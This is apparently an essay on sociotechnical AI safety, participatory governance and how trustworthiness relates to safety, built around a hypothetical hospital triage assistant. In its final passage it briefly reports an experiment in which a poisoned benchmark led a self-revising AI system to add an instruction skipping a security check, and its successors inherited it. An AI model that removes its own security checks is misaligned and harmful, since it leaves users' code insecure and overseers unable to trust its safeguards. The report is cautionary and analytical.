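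Citizens' panels have had less definite results so far. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* reports that about 150 randomly selected Europeans spent three months in discussions that included AI and produced 23 recommendations on democracy. The European Commission said the recommendations would inform its work. Britain's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare has polled the public and held deliberative sessions with patients and others, and its findings "may inform" future regulation.

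There is reasonable evidence that participation can change designs and rules, but only weak evidence that it reduces harm. A trial could test whether it does. Suppose 20 hospitals involve patients in setting up the assistant and 20 similar hospitals don't. Without patient involvement, about 8 patients a year are harmed at each hospital. If participation prevented a quarter of these injuries, the first group would have about 120 in a year and the second about 160. Chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap if the hospitals were otherwise alike.

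### Knowing when to stop

The framework has no rule for when to end the talks. Dobbe and colleagues cite the planners Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who wrote in 1973 that social problems are never solved but only "re-solved", over and over again. Even if that is true, the hospital has to decide by some date whether to switch the assistant on. Delay also favors whichever side prefers the interim arrangement. The assistant's supporters have no reason to finish the talks if it runs in the meantime, and its opponents have no reason to finish them if it stays off.

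*Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial solution. Using Denmark as an example, it proposes giving each provision in a national AI model's constitution one of three labels, which a deliberative body can revise.

| Label | When it applies | Possible example at the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Settled | Deliberation ends without material objection | A clinician must read every urgent message the same day |
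| Contested | An informed disagreement about values persists between groups | The managers would accept more misses for quicker replies, and the patients' group would not |
| Underdetermined | The drafters deliberately leave the matter to those who apply the text | How long to keep messages, if the rules must serve hospitals in several countries |

Anyone who wants a provision labelled "contested" must show that the dispute is about values and that evidence could not resolve it. This prevents a supplier from presenting its miss rate as a matter of opinion. The constitution records a main version and at least one minority version of each contested provision, and the body reconsiders them at each scheduled review.

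That lets each round of deliberation end even if people still disagree. It works best for a chatbot, which can describe both positions to a user. The hospital's assistant can't mark a message both "see now" and "can wait". In such cases, Beltoft and colleagues would let the system follow the main version by default or hand the decision to a person, so the patients' group might still lose in the cases that matter to it.

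### Who controls the process

Powerful organisations can also use participation to win approval for what they have already decided. Dobbe and colleagues acknowledge that participatory design is increasingly open to such misuse. *Power to the People?* (2022) traces participation back through earlier development projects and their colonial legacies, and asks whom participation is supposed to serve.

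Sherry Arnstein's "ladder of citizen participation" (1969), which Beltoft and colleagues use, helps distinguish the cases. On the lowest rungs, an organisation stages participation to legitimise a decision it has already made. On the middle rungs, it informs or consults people but needn't act on what they say. On the highest rungs, citizens share the power to decide or hold it themselves. OpenAI's exercise belongs on the middle rungs because the company chose the prompts and kept the final decision. Consultation can still be worthwhile if it isn't presented as public control.

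Beltoft and colleagues argue that recording minority positions makes capture easier to detect, because an auditor can see whether one group loses in every revision. The auditor would still need to investigate the pattern, since a small group may lose most votes in a fair process too. They also want the same body to draft both the majority and minority versions, so that the minority version doesn't lose because it is poorly drafted.

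Their simulations suggest that a constitution can remain stable even if half the citizens involved act in bad faith. But this result assumes that people with good intentions hold 75% of the seats on the deliberative body, so it applies more to sabotage by the public than to a company or government taking control of the body. A record also doesn't give anyone the power to change a decision, so Dobbe and colleagues want democratic oversight with "the teeth" to respond to new hazards. At the hospital, that might mean letting patients' representatives block a cut in nursing staff until someone has measured its effect on missed emergencies.

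### Harms that won't wait

Some of the dangers can develop faster than a three-month panel can respond. The Joint Committee on Human Rights warns that harms from AI may occur very quickly and on a huge scale. OpenAI had only a few days of test results when it restricted work on Astra, and consulting the public first would have been reckless.

People can, however, deliberate about emergencies in advance. The hospital and its patients could agree that any nurse may suspend the assistant after it misses two emergencies in a week, and that only the full committee may restart it. This would make the assistant quicker to stop than to restart, which is appropriate because its mistakes can kill patients.

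*Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) suggests that AI could speed up consultation by gathering and acting on public opinion at a previously impossible scale. OpenAI's experience supports some caution. A researcher who read the participants' responses inferred that they would want a model to pick up indirect signs of suicidal intent, but the fully automated method missed this preference. OpenAI also concedes that a largely automated process may not seem legitimate, because people find it harder to interpret.

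Besides speed, the most severe risks pose the difficulty of setting thresholds without waiting for harm. Dobbe and colleagues draw on cybernetics, the study of how systems respond to feedback, in which people set thresholds by looking at the results of their actions. Missing a patient is terrible, but a hospital can learn from it and do better with the next. Nobody can responsibly wait for a pandemic to learn where to set the threshold for engineered pathogens. People can still deliberate, but they have to rely on forecasts and tests of capability, and those who would suffer most may have no experience to report.

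### People who can't attend

Some of the people affected live far away, and others aren't born yet. Organisers can do something to include those far away. The Citizens' Track on AI, for example, campaigns to make community assemblies and global citizen deliberation part of international AI governance. Unless someone pays for travel, translation and participants' time, the assemblies will mostly hear from people who can afford to attend.

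Future people can't speak for themselves, so they can only be represented by proxies. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, and a hospital could ask one committee member to argue for the patients of 2050. A proxy can point out drawbacks that everyone else would prefer to ignore. But a proxy can raise only what people today can imagine, whereas the man with the antidepressants told the hospital something it hadn't thought of. This limit is a reason to prefer decisions that later generations can reverse, and to record the reasons for each decision so that they can tell whether those reasons still hold.

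### The several meanings of "sociotechnical"

The word "sociotechnical" can be as unclear as "safe". In *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, Dönmez and Falenska (2026) narrowed 37,260 abstracts from a large archive of language technology research to 281 papers on sociotechnical alignment. Annotators then labelled each paper by the behaviour its researchers wanted from a model. The most common label was "underspecified", for abstracts that didn't clearly state a target. The survey covers one research community and one use of the word, and some papers may have been clearer in the main text. But Dönmez and Falenska found similar problems in closer readings, including safety standards that researchers had taken from existing datasets without checking whether they were valid or representative.

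Dönmez and Falenska use "sociotechnical alignment" for the social desirability of AI behaviour. In one cluster of 32 papers, this often means whether a model reliably refuses harmful requests, which a researcher could test without involving a nurse, a patient or a hospital. Dobbe and colleagues mean the relationship between a system and real-world conditions, and nobody can specify that relationship without involving the people concerned. OpenAI calls its revision of the Model Spec part of a "noisy sociotechnical process", which may mean little more than that both people and software took part.

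Most of this is ambiguity. To address it, Dönmez and Falenska recommend that researchers state what they are aligning, to what, and for whom. Some vagueness would remain even then, because a test in which one nurse clicks through 20 messages is a borderline case of studying the whole system. A hospital that reads about a supplier's "sociotechnical evaluation" will learn more by asking who took part and what they had the power to change.

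## Whether trustworthiness can be studied without safety

Governments and companies promise "trustworthy AI" at least as often as they promise safe AI. Trustworthiness is the set of qualities that make it reasonable to rely on something, and most official lists of those qualities include safety. In their review, Mehrotra and colleagues asked whether vagueness is a problem for the idea of safety. They also asked whether it makes sense to study an AI system's trustworthiness without exploring its safety, as they had noticed researchers mostly do.

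### What the review counted

They searched two AI ethics conferences, AIES and FAccT, for articles from 2018 to 2025 that used the word "trustworthiness". After excluding six extended abstracts, they screened 235 articles and kept the 43 that helped explain what makes a system trustworthy. They then checked which qualities from an international standard each article mentioned. Transparency appeared in 21 of the 43, accountability and explainability in 12 each, and safety in only 3.

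The review also found that 34 of the 43 articles, almost four-fifths, gave no explicit verification or validation, though its discussion section mistakenly gives the figure as "nearly half". Five of the other nine articles relied on surveys, which can measure what people believe about a system but not whether it misses strokes.

These counts cover only two venues, both with a strong Western presence. An article about hospital accidents would also not have been among the 235 if it never used the word "trustworthiness". The review therefore shows that the two communities' articles on trustworthiness seldom mention safety, but not that the communities neglect it.

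The claim about vagueness is less well supported than the counts. Mehrotra and colleagues say they found vagueness in debates about safety, but none of their counts measure it. The claim may still be right, but it comes from the 2021 paper by Dobbe and colleagues, which shares an author with the review, so the review doesn't confirm it independently.

### Trust and what deserves it

Suppose the hospital's assistant tells a patient that the pain in her leg can wait. Its actual trustworthiness depends on how well it sorts messages like hers. Its perceived trustworthiness is how well she thinks it sorts them. She trusts the assistant if she thinks well enough of it to accept the risk and stay home.

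Her opinion of the assistant may not match what she does. She may think well of it but phone a doctor anyway, or think badly of it but stay at home because the phone line is busy. In the second case, a researcher who recorded only her behaviour would wrongly conclude that she trusted it. Mehrotra and colleagues complain that the field mixes measures of trust with measures of trustworthiness, and several articles in their review measured trust by how often people agreed with an AI system.

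Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, tie trust to a particular commitment, which they call a contract. A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it is capable of keeping it. The hospital's assistant might be trustworthy with respect to "never show one patient's message to another" but not "mark every emergency 'see now'". On this account, a claim that the assistant is trustworthy is incomplete unless it specifies what the assistant is supposed to do and in what setting.

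Trust is warranted, in their sense, if the model's trustworthiness causes it. They give the example of a user who trusts a model because of its polished interface. A good interface and a good model often go together, because a developer with a large budget can afford both. But if the model got worse and the interface stayed the same, this user's trust wouldn't change, so it is unwarranted even while the model works well. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) similarly notes that trust can be appropriate without being warranted. The user's trust in the example fits this description when the model is good.

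Jacovi and colleagues turn the definition into a test: researchers measure people's trust, change the model's real trustworthiness, and measure trust again. The hospital could try this on its nurses with invented messages. Suppose the assistant misses 2% of urgent messages in the first week, and the nurses double-check 30 of every 100 "can wait" labels. In the second week, engineers secretly make it miss 10%. If the nurses now check 60 of every 100 labels, their trust responded to the assistant's quality. If they still check 30, their trust probably rests on something else.

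The test works only if people can notice the change. A nurse who read 10,000 real "can wait" messages would see about 2 misses at the lower rate and 10 at the higher one. If the assistant missed only 10 patients a year in the whole hospital, she would probably never see a miss. Personal experience is therefore a poor reason to trust that a system won't fail in rare, serious ways. People have to rely on what Jacovi and colleagues call extrinsic trust, which for AI models amounts to trust in the evaluation. The evaluation may be a test or an expert's opinion, and the trust is only as well founded as the evaluation is reliable.

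### Safety in the official lists

ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022) defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". Mehrotra and colleagues point out that ISO, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the EU AI Act all treat safety as a key component of trustworthiness. In 2019, the European Commission's expert group included "technical robustness and safety" among its seven requirements for trustworthy AI.

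Officials list safety as part of trustworthiness, but it doesn't follow that a system without it can never be trustworthy. NIST says its characteristics rarely all apply in every setting. A system can also meet the ISO definition without being safe, because expectations can be too low. Patients used to waiting two weeks for a reply might be pleased with a system that answers in ten days, even if some of them needed help on the first day.

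Jacovi and colleagues listed the documents and explanation methods that researchers had developed to support each of the EU expert group's requirements. They found neither for "fallback plan and general safety". Safety cases have since filled some of the gap in documentation. But the lack of explanation methods helps explain why safety appears so rarely in research on trustworthiness, since much of that research is about explanations.

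### Why leaving safety out can do harm

If trustworthiness is what makes reliance justified, it has to include safety, because relying on a system isn't justified if doing so exposes people to unacceptable harm. An unsafe system would therefore be untrustworthy, however open or fair it is. This is hard to deny for an assistant that patients rely on to judge their chest pain, but the argument shows only that they shouldn't rely on it for that purpose. They could still reasonably follow its directions to the car park.

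Ignoring safety can also lead researchers to recommend something dangerous. Suppose the assistant wrongly labels 200 urgent patients a year as "can wait", and nobody rereads that pile. Half of these patients doubt the label and phone the hospital, so 100 go without help. The supplier then adds a friendly explanation to each label, and only a fifth of the missed patients phone. Now 160 go without help, although the model hasn't changed. Researchers who measured trust with a questionnaire would count its rise as a success.

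With a better assistant, the same explanation might be worthwhile. If the assistant missed only 10 emergencies a year, the explanation would raise the number of those patients who go without help from 5 to 8. If it also cut the share of routine patients who phone from 5% to 2%, the hospital would get about 30,000 fewer calls a year, and clinicians could use that time for other patients. The hospital can't tell whether the rise in trust is worth having until it knows how many emergencies the assistant misses.

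### Questions that need no safety verdict

Researchers can learn a lot about trust without deciding whether anything is safe. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2023) reviews two Japanese studies by Naomi Aoki. In one, people trusted government chatbots less for questions about parental support than for questions about sorting waste. In the other, more people preferred an AI-assisted nursing-care plan to one made without AI if they heard that a human remained involved in the decision. Aoki was studying how people react to the chatbots and care plans, so she didn't need to know whether they were any good.

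Acting on such a finding can raise safety questions, however. The hospital could raise trust by telling patients that a nurse checks every message. That might still be literally true after the staff cuts, when the nurses skim the queue and catch only 2 of the 10 missed emergencies. Laux and colleagues warn that people may trust a system more because a human is involved, even if that person has little effect on the outcome.

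Researchers can also study explanations without deciding whether a system is safe. Jacovi and colleagues describe a model that is right only half the time, no better than chance, but whose errors follow a pattern. An explanation that reveals the pattern helps people predict when the model will be right. The hospital's assistant might label messages about rashes very well but messages about breathlessness poorly. Researchers could study whether explanations teach nurses to read the messages about breathlessness themselves. They would need to know which labels were wrong, but not how many wrong labels the hospital should accept.

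| Question about the assistant | What the researcher needs to know about its safety |
|---|---|
| What makes patients trust it? | Nothing |
| Did the supplier report its tests truthfully? | What the tests found, but not whether the results are good enough |
| Does nurses' trust follow its quality? | How often it misses emergencies, but not what rate is acceptable |
| Should the hospital encourage patients to trust it? | Whether it is safe for the use the hospital has in mind |
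| Is it trustworthy overall? | Whether it is safe, along with much else |

The finding that only 3 of 43 articles mentioned safety is therefore less alarming than it sounds. An article on the first question can reasonably leave safety out, as long as it doesn't also answer the last one. A count of the articles that left safety out but still answered the last question would have been stronger evidence of a problem.

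### A safe assistant from a dishonest supplier

Suppose the supplier tells the hospital that an independent laboratory tested the assistant and found fewer than 200 misses a year. There is no such laboratory. The figure happens to be correct, and the nurses catch every miss in time, so no patient comes to harm.

The arrangement is safe, but the supplier isn't trustworthy. An investigator could expose the lie without counting missed emergencies. Any trust based on the invented report is also unwarranted in Jacovi and colleagues' sense, because the supplier would have written the same report even if the assistant had missed 2,000 patients.

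The hospital learns more if it judges safety and trustworthiness separately. It needs to know that patients aren't coming to harm at present, and also that it has no good reason to believe what the supplier says about next year. ISO's definition fits this case, because the assistant meets expectations but no one has verified that it does. Someone who takes a broad sociotechnical view could argue that the supplier is part of the system, so its dishonesty makes the system unsafe. The lie does matter for safety, since a supplier that invents a laboratory may also hide the next change to its model, but the hospital still needs both judgements.

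*The Legal Life of Trust* (Angel, 2026) argues that the phrase "trustworthy AI" encourages people to overlook suppliers like this one. In the law of privacy and online platforms, trust concerned organisations that regulators could hold to their duties. AI policy applies the idea to the software instead, and audits and benchmarks now test the software's performance rather than the company's conduct. Angel thinks this plays down unequal power and vulnerability, two defining features of a trust relationship. People are vulnerable to a company's market and political power as well as to its technical errors.

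The invented laboratory supports her argument, because the assistant would do well on any fair benchmark. But her description doesn't fit all of the policy or research. The introduction to the ISO/IEC specification says that people need to know about the trustworthiness of organisations as well as products, and 12 of the 43 articles in the review examined institutions that develop AI.

A supplier's honesty isn't enough to make its product trustworthy either. If a supplier openly reported that its assistant missed 2,000 emergencies a year, the hospital could believe the report and therefore refuse the assistant. Jacovi and colleagues call this warranted distrust and consider it desirable. Mehrotra and colleagues doubt that many suppliers will help bring it about, because companies lose sales when they advertise their products' weaknesses.

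### Trustworthiness as acceptable risk

Mehrotra and colleagues worry that researchers leave safety out of trustworthiness, but Laux and colleagues think that European lawmakers defined trustworthiness almost entirely as safety. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act required high-risk systems to pass an assessment before going on the market, to ensure "a high level of trustworthiness". It banned uses with unacceptable risks and required any risks that remained in high-risk systems to be acceptable. Laux and colleagues conclude that the Commission conflated trustworthiness with the acceptability of risk.

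William Lowrance used almost the same words to define safety in 1976. If a system is trustworthy whenever its risks are acceptable, then trustworthiness and safety are the same property, and nobody can study one without studying the other. But then the assistant with the invented laboratory report counts as trustworthy, which suggests that the definition leaves something out.

Laux and colleagues have several other objections. The proposal left most judgements of acceptability to developers, many of whom could choose to assess their own high-risk systems. Those who hired an outside assessor would choose and pay it, so assessors would have a reason to please developers. Citizens would have little say, although they may judge risks differently from experts. Trustworthiness also has to be maintained over time, through repeated checks and accountability, so a label earned before a system is in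 use can't establish much.

They also doubted that the AI Act would make people trust AI. Trust in institutions is correlated with acceptance of risk, but researchers don't know which causes which. If people accept risks because they trust the institutions that manage them, the public would have to trust the Act before it could increase their trust in AI. None of the 33 empirical studies in their review had participants from the EU, so there was little evidence about how Europeans would respond.

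*How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment of Trust* reads the law more favourably. It treats risk as the basis for "proxies of trustworthiness", such as the CE mark that high-risk systems must carry. A patient can't inspect the assistant's code, but she can look for a mark that regulators oversee. This is a good answer to the charge of conflation, since a proxy for trustworthiness need not be trustworthiness itself. The worry about who does the assessing remains, because a dishonest supplier that assesses its own product could give it the mark.

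Lawmakers also disagreed about the risk standard. A paper summarized by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute compares two versions. The Commission wanted developers to reduce risks "as far as possible", while the European Parliament wanted to consider what was "reasonably" acceptable. The paper found that Parliament's version better served the aim of trustworthy AI without excessive regulation. On this view, a reasonable standard of acceptable risk can support trustworthiness.

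Laux and colleagues were criticising a draft, but much of what they objected to is still in the Act that the EU adopted in 2024. It requires developers to reduce risks as far as technically feasible, and the remaining risk must still be acceptable. According to *Beyond Trustworthy AI*, an aim of the Act's first article is still to promote the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence". Their complaint about a one-off label was somewhat overstated, however, because both the draft and the final Act require developers to keep monitoring high-risk systems after selling them.

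The law's focus on risk may be least adequate in medicine. *The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act and trust* (Solaiman, 2025) reports criticism that this focus neglects the relationships that trust in healthcare depends on. A patient may accept being told she "can wait" by a GP practice that has looked after her for years, but not by one she has never visited, even if the risk is the same.

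### Whether trustworthiness adds vagueness of its own

Some of the vagueness of safety carries over to trustworthiness. If the hospital's assistant is a borderline case of "safe" and good in every other respect, it is also a borderline case of "trustworthy". But if the supplier has faked the assistant's test results, the assistant and supplier together are clearly not trustworthy, even if it remains unclear whether the assistant is safe.

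Trustworthiness also has many components, and improving one can make another worse. Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, examines fairness, privacy, robustness, explainability and the measurement of uncertainty, and gives examples of conflict for every pair. One of the clearest conflicts is between fairness and privacy. The leading approach to private training is differential privacy, which limits how much the trained model can depend on any one record. Let D and D′ be two sets of training data that differ by one record, M the training method, and S any set of possible results. Differential privacy requires

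Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

If ε is 0.1 and δ is close to zero, including one patient's message can make any result at most about 11% more likely. Someone who studies the trained model can therefore learn very little about whether it was trained on her message.

Developers usually achieve this by limiting how much each example can change the model during training, and then adding random noise. If an example's influence is above the limit, the method reduces it to the limit. Suppose the limit is 1, a typical message has an influence of 0.5, and a message in a patient's second language has an influence of 4 because the model handles such messages badly. The limit reduces the second message's influence from eight times that of the first to twice, so the model learns less from the patients it already serves badly.

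Measures to improve fairness can also reduce privacy. To check whether the assistant treats second-language writers fairly, the hospital has to record who they are, which is sensitive information. Giving a small group more weight in training can also make the model memorise that group's messages, so an attacker can more easily find out whose messages were in the training data. Making a model robust to deliberately misleading inputs can reduce privacy too. Cresswell cites a study of six defences against such inputs, all of which made these privacy attacks more successful.

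Cresswell deliberately looked for harmful interactions and acknowledges that helpful ones exist, so the paper doesn't show how often aspects of trustworthiness conflict. It mentions safety only in passing, but the privacy example could easily affect safety at the hospital, where second-language writers send 500 urgent messages a year. If private training raised the assistant's miss rate on these messages from 2% to 4%, it would miss 20 a year instead of 10.

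The hospital can measure both the privacy it gains and the emergencies it misses, so these conflicts aren't vagueness. Vagueness arises when someone asks which version of the assistant is more trustworthy. As with Alder and Birch, the answer depends on how much weight each quality gets, and the meaning of "trustworthy" allows many weights. "Safer" has the same problem when products cause several kinds of harm, but "more trustworthy" has it to a greater degree. Cresswell's five qualities form 10 pairs that might conflict, and adding safety makes 15.

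A single score would hide the problem. Suppose the hospital rates products from 0 to 1 on five qualities and takes the average. A product that scores 0.1 for safety and 1 for everything else gets 0.82, while one that scores 0.8 throughout gets 0.80, so the dangerous product ranks higher. The hospital could instead require a minimum score for each quality, but it would then have to choose five cut-offs, each with borderline cases. Mehrotra and colleagues say there is no ground truth about how much trustworthiness a given score represents, and want developers to justify how they select and combine their measures.

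Much of the remaining unclarity comes from ambiguity. "Trustworthy" may describe a product or its provider, and it may refer to how much people trust a system or how much trust the system deserves. A supplier that reports "92% trustworthiness" might have surveyed its users or tested its model, and the hospital can find out which by asking.

The hospital should also ask which version of the model each result describes. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveys AI systems that revise themselves. It cites an experiment in which a poisoned benchmark led such a system to add an instruction to skip a security check on websites. Its successors inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks, even after further development on a clean benchmark. Pu and colleagues therefore want evidence about improvement, constraints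 and human oversight to come from the same evolving system. If the hospital's supplier tested privacy on its March model, fairness on its June model and safety on its September model, it could pass all three tests without ever having sold a model that was private, fair and safe.
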